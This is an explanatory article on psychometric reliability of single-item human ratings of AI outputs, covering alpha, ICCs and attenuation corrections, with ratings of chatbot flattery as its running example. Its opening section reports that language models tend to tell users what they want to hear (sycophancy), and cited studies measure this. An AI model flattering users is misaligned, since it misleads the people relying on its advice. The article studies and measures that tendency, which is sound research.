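# The reliability of single-item human ratings of AI outputs

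## What does it mean for a rating to be reliable?

A single-item rating of an AI output is a rater's judgement of one quality of that output, given by answering one question on one scale. For example, a rater might read a chatbot's reply to someone who wants advice and answer the question "How flattering is this reply?" with a number from 1 to 7. Such ratings are reliable to the extent that they stay consistent when another rater reads the same reply, or when the same rater reads it on another day. Consistency can mean that the new number is close to the old one, or that the reply still ranks above the same other replies. The theory of reliability comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety.

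Flattery is a good example because it has no answer key. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and some researchers now measure it with questions of this kind. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) collected thousands of conversations in which people consulted a chatbot before an economic decision. A language model scored each conversation for flattery from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), and the economists checked their measures of sycophancy against the ratings of human research assistants. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked participants to each read one conversation and mark, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the chatbot "showed excessive flattery", one of eight statements in the finished scale.

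Psychologists mostly avoid relying on one question. Kline (2020), in *Psychometrics*, calls the practice far from ideal because a single question about, for example, satisfaction with life misses much of what the phrase covers, and the answer can shift with the respondent's mood that day. Coverage may be less of a concern for a question about flattery in one reply, which is much narrower, but the concern about shifting answers still applies fully.

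### True score and error

Classical test theory, which grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, splits every observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score of an output is the average rating it would get over all the raters and occasions the evaluator wants to generalise to. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that this makes the true score a matter of definition. Investigators decide what counts as a repetition of the measurement, and no choice is right for every purpose. The same reply may have a different true score for an evaluator who cares about ordinary users than for one who cares about trained annotators.

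Error is the difference between a rating and the average the same output would get over many repeated ratings. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, illustrate this with a walk to work that takes 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 the day after. The best guess at the true time is 16 minutes, and the half-minute differences are error. When an output has only one rating, there are no repeated measurements to average.

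Errors that arise in this way average out to zero for every output, whatever its true score, so across a set of outputs they do not correlate with the true scores. When two quantities do not correlate, the variance of their sum (variance being the average squared distance from the mean) is simply the sum of their variances:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

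Reliability is the share of the total that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in true scores. It runs from 0, where the ratings are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no error. It also equals the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same outputs, provided their errors are independent and equally large. The two sets then have only the true scores in common, so their covariance equals the true-score variance. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability from repeated ratings, even though they can't observe the true scores.

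A ratio has no units, which makes it hard to picture. The standard error of measurement puts the error back into scale points. It is the standard deviation of the errors, or the typical distance between an observed score and its true score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

### An invented example

Suppose a team collects outputs from a range of chatbots and has people rate them for flattery from 1 to 7. Each output gets one rating, from its own randomly drawn rater. The invented figures below divide the variance of the ratings among four sources.

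| Source of differences between ratings | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outputs: some are more flattering than others, averaged over raters and occasions | 0.60 |
| Rater severity: some raters give higher numbers to everything | 0.30 |
| Stable personal reactions: a rater consistently finds one particular output more, or less, flattering than other raters do | 0.50 |
| Momentary fluctuation: mood, attention, a slip of the finger | 0.60 |
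| Total | 2.00 |

The team wants to tell outputs apart, so only the 0.60 in the top row is true-score variance, and the remaining 1.40 is error. One rating by one randomly drawn rater therefore has a reliability of 0.60/2.00 = 0.30 and a standard error of measurement of √1.40 = 1.18 points.

If these errors follow a bell curve, 95% of the ratings for an output with a true score of 4 would fall between 1.7 and 6.3, which is most of the scale. Ignoring ties, two outputs whose true scores differ by a full point would be ranked in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. If one rater scored an output two points above the average, a new rater would be expected to score it only 0.6 points above, because on average 70% of the original difference was error. Choosing the top-rated replies as examples of flattery therefore also selects for raters who score generously and for moments when a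 rater happened to score unusually high.

Kline regards reliability coefficients between 0.70 and 0.90 as generally adequate for research on groups, and suggests that scores with a reliability below 0.50 should probably not be used in any analysis, because they contain more noise than signal. The invented ratings, at 0.30, fall below that cutoff. But 0.30 is the reliability of a single rating, and averaging several people's ratings of each output gives more reliable scores.

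### The same question, different outputs

The flattery question's reliability of 0.30 depends on which outputs are rated, even if the question, the raters and the errors stay the same. If all the outputs come from one restrained chatbot, their true scores might have a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.60, and reliability would fall to 0.10/1.50, or 0.07. If the team deliberately mixes grovelling replies with curt ones, the true-score variance might be 3.00, and reliability would rise to 3.00/4.40, or 0.68. The standard error of measurement is 1.18 points in all three cases, and the raters are no better or worse at judging flattery.

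This is why Kline insists that reliability is a property of scores in a particular sample, and why Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, warns against applying a coefficient from one population to another. Lee and Harris describe the standard error as relatively insensitive to the group under study, but add that it usually varies along the score scale. On a scale that stops at 7, for example, the rating of an output with a true score of 6.8 can be almost no higher than that score, so a standard error of 1.18 can't hold at every point on the scale. Standard errors also can't be compared across scales of different lengths, because 1.18 points is a smaller part of a scale from 1 to 9 than of a scale from 1 to 5.

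A reliability coefficient depends on how much the rated outputs differ, and researchers often choose outputs for their contrast. In two of the studies by Rehani and colleagues, some conversations came from a chatbot told to agree and flatter, and others from a chatbot told to challenge the user. Answers to the flattery statement had a standard deviation of about 1.5, on a scale where the largest possible is about 2. Such contrast is useful for building a scale, but a reliability coefficient from those conversations would probably be too high for a batch of everyday replies, which differ from one another much less.

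*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) calculates its reliability coefficients from a pool of Korean essays by students and four language models. On topic alignment, the students average 3.67 out of 5 and the models 4.97. The gap between the two groups similarly adds to the variance that counts as signal, and most of that variance would disappear without the students.

### Agreement and validity

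Three of the four models in the Korean study averaged exactly 5.00 on topic alignment, which means that every reader gave every one of their essays full marks. The readers agreed perfectly, but their marks could not distinguish one of these essays from another. The reliability of these marks is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

*When to use agreement versus reliability measures* (2006) distinguishes agreement, which concerns how close repeated measurements are to each other, from reliability, which concerns whether one can tell the objects apart despite measurement errors. Reliability can also be high when agreement is low. Kline gives two sets of scores for the same five people: 10, 15, 25, 32, 36 and 15, 20, 30, 37, 41. No person gets the same score twice, but the correlation is 1.0 because each second score is five points higher than the first. Two raters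 of flattery who differed only in severity would produce the same pattern. This difference is harmless for ranking outputs if both raters rate all of them, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a reply exceeds a fixed limit of flattery.

Percent agreement is particularly easy to overinterpret. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), two language models each matched the human ratings 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance, was only 0.34 to 0.44 for the human–model pairs. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced matches in roughly 62 to 68% of cases, as happens when most ratings fall into the same one or two categories.

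A reliable rating may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, an online textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. The problem is less clear-cut for ratings of flattery. Rehani and colleagues found that people tended to rate the chatbots they saw as more sycophantic as more empathetic too. Warmth and sycophancy may really go together in chatbots, as those researchers suspect, or raters may be mistaking kindness for flattery. If all raters consistently made that mistake, their ratings would be highly reliable but the true score would be wrong, because it is an average that includes any mistake everyone shares.

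Although high reliability can't establish validity, low reliability limits it. Revelle and Condon show that a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than with its own true score, and that this correlation is the square root of the reliability. In the invented example, a reliability of 0.30 limits the correlation to √0.30, or about 0.55. Even if flattery fully determined how much users trusted a reply, single ratings of flattery would correlate with a perfect measure of trust at no more than about 0.55.

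### What are the ratings supposed to tell apart?

So far the outputs have been the object of measurement, meaning the things the ratings are meant to distinguish. That choice determined which row of the table counted as signal. Revelle and Condon use the example of weather, where a meteorologist studies the day-to-day variation that a climate scientist has to filter out.

The same ratings can also be used to measure how severe or generous each rater is, which a manager of annotators might want to know. For this purpose, the rater-severity variance of 0.30 is the true-score variance, and differences between outputs count as error, because a rater who happened to get a good output will look generous. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.30/2.00 = 0.15 as a measure of its rater, half its reliability as a measure of the output.

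AI studies differ in what they set out to measure. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the effects of the rated text, the question and the rater on a rating, and compares language models with humans as raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) measures the people who wrote the essays, and treats writing tasks and raters, human or AI, as sources of error. Stanford AIMS Lab is mostly concerned with measuring models, and its opening example is a benchmark on which the top two models swap places when a colleague reruns it.

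Conlon and Schwardmann use their one flattery question for several of these purposes. They have a score for each conversation, and they average the scores by task to see whether flattery is associated with the chatbot's effect on people's decisions. They also compare models by sending 60 standard opening messages to 54 further models and averaging the flattery scores of each model's replies. Differences between replies from the same model are error when models are compared, and averaging over 60 replies reduces that error, but such differences are what the question should measure when single conversations are compared. The question could therefore work well for ranking models and badly for ranking conversations, or the reverse if the models hardly differ, so a reliability coefficient for one use would be a poor guide to the other.

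Naming the object of measurement determines which variance belongs in the numerator, but not how large it is. A team with one rating per output can compute only the total variance in the table, 2.00. The total would be the same if the outputs accounted for 1.90 and error for 0.10, but the reliability would be 0.95 instead of 0.30. To separate output variance from error, the team needs some kind of repetition. Psychologists usually get it by asking several questions about the same thing and checking how strongly the answers vary together, which they call internal consistency. With only one question, the repetition has to come from another source, such as a second rater or a second day.

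## Why can Cronbach's alpha not be computed for a single item?

Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, estimates the reliability of a total score from the answers to the separate questions. The psychologist Lee Cronbach gave the coefficient its name in 1951, and researchers like it because they need to question each respondent only once. For a scale of k items the formula is:

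alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

### Three questions, then one

Suppose the team from the invented example asks each rater two more questions, "How much does this reply overpraise the user?" and "How eager is this reply to please?", and adds up the three answers. As before, each output has its own randomly drawn rater. Suppose also that the three questions measure the same quality equally well, so that a rater's answers about one output differ only because of momentary fluctuation. Each answer then has a variance of 2.00, as in the earlier table. Any two answers about the same output share the variance from the output's flattery (0.60), the rater's severity (0.30) and the rater's personal reaction (0.50), so their covariance is 1.40.

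| | Flattering | Overpraising | Eager to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Overpraising | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Eager to please | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

The variance of the total is the sum of all nine cells, 14.40, and the three item variances on the diagonal add up to 6.00. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 6.00/14.40) = 0.875.

With one question, only the top left cell of the table remains. The total is the single answer, so the sum of the item variances and the variance of the total are both 2.00, and the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. The factor in front is 1/0, which is undefined, so alpha is undefined however many outputs the team collects.

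An equivalent formula, which Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, use to explain what alpha depends on, makes the reason easier to see:

alpha = k² × average covariance between items / variance of the total score

Here 9 × 1.40/14.40 is again 0.875. Classical test theory assumes that errors on different questions are uncorrelated, so any covariance between two answers must come from their true scores. The covariances therefore indicate how much true-score variance the total contains. A single question has no other question to covary with, and its own variance mixes true-score variance with error variance.

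Being unable to compute alpha doesn't mean the team's question is unreliable, because alpha can't be computed for any single question, however good. The question already had a reliability of 0.30 before anyone added two more. The team can still estimate its reliability by having a second rater score the same outputs, or the same rater score them again on another day, since either gives pairs of ratings with a covariance.

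### What does alpha estimate?

Most of the rise from 0.30 to 0.875 occurs because one rater answered all three questions, not because the total measures flattery better. A generous rater or an unusual personal reaction pushes all three answers the same way. Differences between outputs contribute 9 × 0.60 = 5.40 to the total's variance of 14.40, so its reliability as a measure of the outputs is only 5.40/14.40 = 0.375. A mood that lasts through the three questions can also push the answers the same way. If it accounts for half of the momentary fluctuation, alpha rises to 0.94 while the reliability for outputs falls to 0.33.

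Ellis (2021) points out in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* that researchers who report alpha usually don't say whether their true score is an average over days, places, raters or some combination of these.

Many textbooks present alpha as a conservative estimate of reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt defend this view, arguing that alpha cannot exceed the reliability of the total score if errors on different questions do not correlate. The two are equal when true scores on any two questions differ by the same amount for everyone. Sijtsma and Pfadt use an absurd example to show that alpha can be far too low, in which researchers add up each person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Alpha would be close to 0 because the three have little in common, but reliability would be close to 1 because a second measurement would give much the same values.

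Critics object that alpha can be too high when errors correlate. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that the theory from which the lower bound follows excludes correlated errors. That reply is correct but doesn't help the flattery team. The 0.875 is exactly right as the reliability of one rater's lasting opinion of an output, but the team counts rater severity as error. Severity affects all three answers, which makes it a correlated error, so alpha is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the reliability the team wants.

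Alpha is also commonly described as the mean of all split-half reliabilities. To get a split-half reliability, a researcher divides the questions into two halves, correlates the half-scores and adjusts the result for the full length. *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) explains that the description holds if the adjustment takes the halves' standard deviations into account. With the better-known Spearman–Brown adjustment, it holds only if all the questions have equal standard deviations. *Coefficient Alpha and the Reliability of Composite Measurements* (1966) had already pointed out that the description depends on a condition in Cronbach's derivation.

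Cronbach treated a test's questions as a random sample from a larger pool, and alpha as an estimate of how well scores on two such samples would correlate. Ellis prefers this interpretation to treating alpha as a lower bound on reliability, but shows by simulation that the estimate can be poor for short tests. He drew 1,000 five-question tests from a pool that covered two unrelated abilities, and alpha ranged from 0.16 to 0.75, even though each test had 10,000 simulated respondents.

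By the end of his life, Cronbach no longer considered alpha the best tool for most purposes. In notes published as *My current thoughts on coefficient alpha and successor procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004), he treated it as a special case of generalisability theory, which estimates a separate variance for each source of error. Alpha covers the case where only the questions vary. He had named it after the first letter of the Greek alphabet because he imagined companion coefficients, including one for consistency over occasions, but he never wrote the papers on them.

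### What a high alpha leaves open

Alpha from a single sitting does not measure stability over time. Cortina recommends a retest when errors associated with the passage of time are a concern. Alpha also cannot show whether raters agree if only one rater has seen each output.

Researchers' most common mistake about alpha concerns how many qualities a test measures. Ellis cites a survey of 534 authors in leading journals, 80% of whom drew a wrong inference about alpha, apparently because they took it as evidence that a test measures one thing. Cortina uses two sets of four questions to show why alpha is not evidence of this. In one set, all the questions correlate with each other at 0.30. In the other, the questions form two pairs. Questions in the same pair correlate at 0.70, but questions from different pairs correlate at only 0.10, which suggests that the set measures two separate qualities.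 The average correlation is 0.30 in both sets, so standardised alpha, the version that uses correlations instead of covariances, is 0.63 in both.

Alpha also rises with the number of questions. An alpha of 0.80 requires an average correlation between questions of 0.57 when there are three questions, but only 0.28 when there are ten. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that even a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might only be a reliable measure of which models saw the test material in training.

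Alpha can be computed for two questions, but it then depends on a single covariance. Eisinga, te Grotenhuis and Pelzer (2012), in *The reliability of a two-item scale*, recommend the Spearman–Brown formula instead, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two questions. In one of their examples, where one question reflects the quality much more weakly than the other, the true reliability is 0.69, alpha is 0.44 and Spearman–Brown gives 0.62. Both coefficients can be inflated if the two questions have nearly the same wording, because people may repeat their first answer. Eisinga and colleagues know of no statistical test that could detect this with only two questions.

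### Raters or models in place of questions

The formula for alpha works on any table of numbers. *How to Measure the Reliability of Tasks in Experimental Psychology* illustrates the usual layout with 12 participants and 10 trials, where each participant has a row and each trial has a column. The rows are the things being measured, and the columns are repeated measurements of them. An evaluator with only one question can therefore still compute an alpha by using something other than questions as the columns.

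With only one question, the natural choice is to compute alpha across raters. Suppose three people each rate all the outputs on the single flattery question. One person's severity adds the same amount to all of their ratings, so it contributes no variance to their column, leaving a variance of 1.70. Two people's ratings share only the flattery of the outputs, so their covariance is 0.60. Alpha is 9 × 0.60/8.70 = 0.62. This is much lower than the 0.875 from asking one rater three questions, but it does describe how consistently the three people's average rating ranks the outputs.

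This alpha equals a form of the intraclass correlation (ICC), a reliability coefficient calculated from variance components. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* and *Intraclass reliability for assessing how well Taiwan constrained hospital-provided medical services* both identify it as the two-way consistency ICC for the average of all the raters. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for text annotation, equates alpha with a one-way ICC. The two can't be equal in general, because a one-way ICC counts differences in raters' severity as error, whereas adding two points to all of one rater's scores leaves alpha unchanged.

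Used this way, alpha can't show whether raters give the same numbers, and it measures the reliability of their average rating, not of a single rating. With ten raters instead of three, alpha in the example would be 0.85, even though pairs of raters would agree no better than before.

Putting AI models in the columns is riskier. In *SEE2REFINE*, Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to design signals that automated vehicles use to communicate with other road users. In their user study, nine people rated signals that five language models had designed for a pair of eyes on the vehicle, and another nine rated signals for a light bar. Participants answered six separate questions about the signals, including ones on trust and perceived safety. Xia and colleagues report alphas of 0.925 for the eyes and 0.953 for the light bar, which they call excellent internal consistency. They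 also report ICCs of 0.131 and 0.087.

The explanation probably lies in the layout of the data. Xia and colleagues computed alpha "within each metric across the five models", which suggests one row per participant and one column per model. Their other results support this reading. For each question they report an F statistic, which compares the differences between the models' average ratings with the inconsistency in how participants rated the models relative to each other. If the models had been the rows and the participants the columns, alpha would be exactly 1 − 1/F, which gives these values:

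| Question | Eyes | Light bar |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message meant for me? | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Perceived safety | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Mental workload | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Acceptance | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Consistency with the intended message | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Xia and colleagues state that alpha exceeded 0.90 on every question, but only one of these twelve values does. With participants as rows, a high alpha means that people who gave one model high ratings also gave the other models high ratings. Alpha can therefore be high because some participants are consistently more lenient than others, even if all five models produced equally good signals.

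Differences in leniency between raters also explain why the ICCs are so low. An ICC for absolute agreement counts these differences as error, so they lower the ICC even though they raise alpha. The published alphas and F statistics together imply an average ICC of about 0.10 for a single rater of either display, which is close to the reported ICCs.

Xia and colleagues argue that internal consistency is what matters for their study, since they compare the models within each participant. But comparing within participants removes each person's general leniency, which is what their alphas measure. The values in the table are better suited to this comparison, although five models are too few to estimate them precisely. These values suggest that the average rating from nine people separated the models moderately well on most questions and hardly at all on the mental workload of the light bar.

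### Is it worth adding questions?

An evaluator could also write more questions about the same quality and compute alpha as usual. Averaging the answers reduces the effect of slips and misreadings, and the extra questions can cover more of a broad concept. Sycophancy, for example, may include praise, agreement and a reluctance to criticise, and the eight statements of Rehani and colleagues cover more of it than one question about flattery could. Eisinga and colleagues advise making the questions as different as the definition of the concept allows.

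Evaluators who want a high alpha have an incentive to write near-duplicate questions, because the answers correlate strongly. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* therefore treats an alpha above 0.90 as grounds for suspicion. The risk is greatest for a narrow quality, such as how flattering one reply is, because questions about it soon become paraphrases of each other.

Even questions with different content can produce misleading consistency if raters answer all of them from one overall impression. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, found signs of this in language-model raters. Lin combined 11 models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and applied them to 189 interviews. The 660 raters that scored eight symptoms of depression separately and added up the scores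 had a median alpha of 0.91 over the eight symptoms.

To check validity, Lin compared the scores with a questionnaire that the interviewees had filled in themselves. Lin used the AUC, which is the probability that a rater gives a higher score to someone who screened positive for depression than to someone who didn't. Across raters, the correlation between alpha and the AUC was 0.02, and it was −0.06 in a second set of 86 interviews. Lin suggests that a model can rate all the symptoms consistently from one overall impression, whether that impression is right or wrong.

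Alpha gave some indication of a rater's AUC in Lin's study. Among raters built from the same model, the median correlation between the two was 0.51, and 0.34 in the second set. The consistency of a model's scores when Lin reworded the instructions was a better guide. It correlated with the AUC at 0.71 across all raters, and at 0.67 in the second set. This is encouraging for single-item ratings, because an evaluator can vary the wording of one question without building a scale.

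*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) suggests a further check for language models that simulate survey respondents. If the models' answers correlate more strongly than real people's but vary less on each question, a high alpha probably reflects stereotyped profiles, in which all the answers rise and fall together. A general impression can also influence human raters' answers (the halo effect), but we can't tell from Lin's figures how strongly it affects people who rate chatbots.

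For the flattery team, extra questions are a poor use of the raters' time even without a halo effect. Asking one rater three questions raises the reliability for outputs from 0.30 to 0.375, and asking an unlimited number could raise it only to 0.60/1.40 = 0.43, because the same person's severity and personal reactions affect every answer. Asking three different raters one question each also yields three answers per output, and their average has a reliability of 0.60/(0.60 + 1.40/3) = 0.56.

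## Can other questions reveal how reliable a single item is?

A team that can't ask extra questions about every output could ask them about some outputs and use the answers to estimate how reliable its single question is. Psychologists who study job attitudes have done this since the 1990s, with a formula that goes back to Spearman.

### The correction for attenuation

Suppose x is the answer to the single question and y is the score on a longer scale for the same quality. If their errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the covariance of x and y is simply the covariance of the true scores:

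covariance of x and y = true correlation × standard deviation of true x × standard deviation of true y

By the definition of reliability, the standard deviation of the true scores is the observed standard deviation times the square root of the reliability. Substituting this for both x and y, and then dividing by the two observed standard deviations, gives the observed correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

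Error thus weakens ("attenuates") correlations, and *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a classic textbook, points out that collecting more observations doesn't help. By the same formula, noise in human ratings limits how closely an automated judge can appear to agree with them. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates this limit for the models it tests.

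Researchers mostly use the formula to estimate the true correlation between two different qualities. To get the reliability of a single question, they solve it for x instead:

reliability of x = observed correlation² / (true correlation² × reliability of y)

The observed correlation comes from the data, and researchers usually use alpha as the reliability of y. They have to assume the true correlation, because estimating it would require the reliability they are trying to find. Most set it to 1, which assumes that the question and the scale measure exactly the same thing.

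Suppose each rater in the flattery study answers the flattery question and then eight more questions about the same reply. As in the earlier three-question example, each question has a variance of 2.00 and each pair has a covariance of 1.40. The total of the eight extra answers has a variance of 8 × 2.00 + 56 × 1.40 = 94.40 and an alpha of 0.95. Its covariance with the flattery question is 8 × 1.40 = 11.20, so their correlation is 11.20/√(2.00 × 94.40) = 0.815. With a true correlation of 1, the flattery question has a reliability of 0.815²/0.95 = 0.70.

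If the team assumed a true correlation of 0.90, the same data would give a reliability of 0.86. Assuming a correlation below 0.84 would give a reliability above 1, which is impossible. The data are therefore compatible with any reliability from 0.70 to 1, and researchers describe the lowest value as a minimum estimate.

The estimate is a minimum only if the other assumptions hold, and they don't hold here because the same person answered all nine questions. As with alpha, the 0.70 is the reliability of one rater's lasting opinion, while the reliability for telling outputs apart is still 0.30.

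The estimate can also be too high if alpha is too low, because alpha is in the denominator. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had a version of this problem when it corrected the correlations between people's questionnaire scores. Using 16 short subscales instead of seven full scales led to underestimated alphas, so the correction raised the correlations too much.

### Estimates for jobs and teaching

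Wanous and Reichers (1996), in *Estimating the Reliability of a Single-Item Measure*, tried the method on three job attitudes: overall satisfaction, how much say employees felt they had in decisions, and how much say they wanted. The average minimum estimate was 0.57, but they argued that a realistic, still conservative figure was at least 0.70. Lowering the assumed true correlation from 1 to about 0.90 would raise the estimate from 0.57 to 0.70, so whether a question looks mediocre or acceptable can depend entirely on that assumption.

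The estimate also depends on the method. Wanous and Hudy (2001), in *Single-Item Reliability*, analysed ratings of college teaching by 323,262 students in 10,682 classes. Both of their methods are supposed to give a minimum for the reliability of a single question, but for the same question the correction for attenuation gave 0.64 and factor analysis gave 0.88. Factor analysis splits the variance of each question into a part it shares with the other questions (the communality), a stable part specific to that question, and error. Both stable parts belong to the question's reliability, so the communality alone should be a minimum.

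Wanous and Hudy also found a higher reliability for class averages (0.82) than for individual students' ratings (0.70). If an AI output corresponds to a class and its raters to the students, the 0.82 applies to the average of about 30 raters, not to a single rating. The analysis of individuals counts lasting disagreements between students in the same class as true differences, so the 0.70 doesn't measure how well one student's rating identifies good teaching either. Ginns and Barrie (2004), in *Reliability of single-item ratings of quality in higher education*, got 0.92 with a method that accounts for the grouping of students into classes, and they recommend the overall class rating for large samples.

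Loo (2002), in *A caveat on using single‐item versus multiple‐item scales*, is less enthusiastic after applying the correction to two questionnaires on belief in a just world. Loo gives single questions qualified support when the quality being measured is homogeneous, but prefers several questions when it is complex. The essay *Single-Item Measures Are Better Than You Think* makes a similar distinction and notes that most of the 91 single-item measures in a later series of studies had good psychometric properties.

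Factor analysis can already provide a reliability estimate for a question about AI flattery. In the third study by Rehani and colleagues, the statement about excessive flattery had a standardised loading of 0.76 on a factor called obsequiousness, which it shared with two other statements. Squaring the loading gives a communality of 0.58, which is the statement's minimum reliability. But each participant rated only one conversation, and rated it on all the statements, so this estimate includes differences between raters as signal. The contrast between flattering and challenging chatbots probably raised the estimate further.

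### Using the other questions in a test

Psychometricians have also developed ways to estimate the reliability of each question in a longer test. *Methods for Estimating Item-Score Reliability* (Zijlmans, van der Ark and colleagues, 2018) compared four of them. One is the correction for attenuation, with the total of the remaining questions as y. The question itself has to be left out of that total because its error would otherwise be in both of the scores being correlated.

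Guttman's lambda-6 uses regression to predict the answers to one question from the answers to all the others. The estimate of that question's reliability is the share of variance that the regression explains. It tends to be too low because errors in the other answers make them imperfect predictors. In the flattery example, it would be 0.66. The correction for attenuation compensates for those errors by dividing the same 0.66 by the alpha of 0.95, which gives 0.70.

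The Molenaar–Sijtsma method tries to work out what would happen if people answered the same question twice, independently. For a yes-or-no question, reliability is:

(share of yes both times − share of yes²) / (share of yes × share of no)

If half the answers to a question are yes, and 35% would be yes both times if it were asked twice, its reliability is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.40. Asking once gives the 50% but not the 35%. The method estimates the 35% from how often a yes to this question goes with a yes to other questions that have nearly the same share of yes answers. This works if all the questions measure one quality and their order of difficulty is the same at every level of that quality.

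The fourth method sorts respondents into hidden classes and calculates how consistently members of each class would answer.

Zijlmans and colleagues tested the methods on simulated answers with known reliabilities (0.05 to 0.41). Their standard set-up had 1,000 respondents and six yes-or-no questions, and they varied one feature at a time, such as the number of questions or respondents. The Molenaar–Sijtsma method and the correction for attenuation were the most accurate overall. Lambda-6 gave the least variable estimates, but they were consistently too low. The hidden-class method was right on average, though its estimates varied a lot. The estimates were less accurate when some questions separated respondents much more sharply than others, or when the test measured two qualities. The researchers consider both situations common in practice and expect the methods to underestimate reliability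 in them.

In *Item-Score Reliability in Empirical-Data Sets and Its Relationship With Other Item Indices* (Zijlmans, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2018), the same group applied three of the methods to 16 real data sets, on subjects from verbal intelligence to loneliness. Estimates from the correction for attenuation ranged from 0.00 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.30, and the other two methods had means of 0.29 and 0.34. The researchers therefore suggest 0.3 as a realistic lower bound for a question's reliability, instead of the 0.7 that Wanous and others had proposed. However, their questions came from multi-item tests, where no question is used alone. A bound of 0.3 may be sensible for deciding which questions to keep in such a test, but it is well below the 0.50 that Kline considers necessary for using a score in any analysis.

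Zhang and Colvin (2024), in *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*, simulated the case where an evaluator has one stand-alone question and a separate scale. The scale had 6, 12 or 18 questions, which were either equally or unequally good at separating respondents. The correlation between the stand-alone question and the scale was 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, and there were 400 or 1,000 respondents. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of the 36 combinations and compared five methods, adding factor analysis to the other four.

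The Molenaar–Sijtsma method was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, in 31 of the 36 conditions, and the correction for attenuation in three others. Zhang and Colvin recommend reporting both estimates as a range, which they say gives the most precise estimate of the range in 94.44% of cases. That figure is the share of conditions (34 of 36) in which one of the two methods was the most accurate, not how often the true reliability falls within the range. Their results show that the median estimates of both methods were too low in 25 conditions, so a typical range in those conditions would have missed the true value.

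The simulation is also weak evidence about the effect of the assumed true correlation. If that correlation is really 0.65, setting it to 1 should make the reliability estimate from the correction for attenuation 58% too low. But the largest median shortfall in any condition was 34%, and Zhang and Colvin found no significant effect of the correlation on the errors. The correlations they simulated may therefore not be the true correlations that the formula uses.

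All these methods use the item's covariance with other answers to separate true-score variance from error variance, and they differ only in how they use it. They therefore need at least one other measure of the quality being rated, and some need several.

### What would this take for AI outputs?

The 0.70 figure for job satisfaction doesn't directly apply to ratings of AI outputs. Employee surveys measure the respondents themselves, so researchers want to know each person's own reaction to the job. When people rate AI outputs, personal reactions are usually error. Reliability also depends on the spread of true scores, which differs between the two settings.

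Some AI studies do treat the rater's opinion as the target. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), 193 participants used a language model and then rated how reliable its answers seemed. The developers argue that no second rater could supply that judgement, so they rely on internal consistency. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings by language models, instead estimates the reliability of a single rater in a pilot with 30 drawings. It says this reliability depends on the rater pool and the questions, and is unknown before data collection.

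For the flattery team, the equivalent would be a calibration study that collects answers to both the single question and a longer scale for a random sample of the team's outputs. The scale of Rehani and colleagues is an obvious candidate, but the team would have to leave out its flattery statement. Most of the remaining statements concern agreement and excitement, which are related to flattery but distinct from it, so it would be hard to defend assuming a true correlation of 1 between the single question and the scale.

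Even with a perfectly matched scale, the result depends on who answers the questions and which reliability the team puts into the formula. The table uses the eight extra questions from the example and assumes a true correlation of 1.

| Who answers the longer scale? | Reliability assumed for the scale | Estimate for the single question |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater | Alpha, 0.95 | 0.70 |
| A different rater | Alpha, 0.95 | 0.13 |
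| A different rater | Reliability for telling outputs apart, 0.41 | 0.30 |

Only the last row is correct. When different raters answer the question and the scale, the two are correlated only because both reflect how flattering the outputs are, and the correlation falls from 0.815 to 0.35. Alpha is the wrong reliability for the scale here because it describes one rater's lasting opinion. To find the correct value, 0.41, the team would need two raters to complete the whole scale for the same outputs.

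But a team that can get two raters per output could ask both of them the single question. The correlation between their answers would be 0.30, and the team wouldn't need a scale or an assumption about the true correlation. This estimate would also be more precise. With 400 outputs, the minimum that Zhang and Colvin cite for reliability studies, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.39. The interval for the indirect estimate would run from about 0.17 to 0.46, even if the team knew the scale's reliability exactly.

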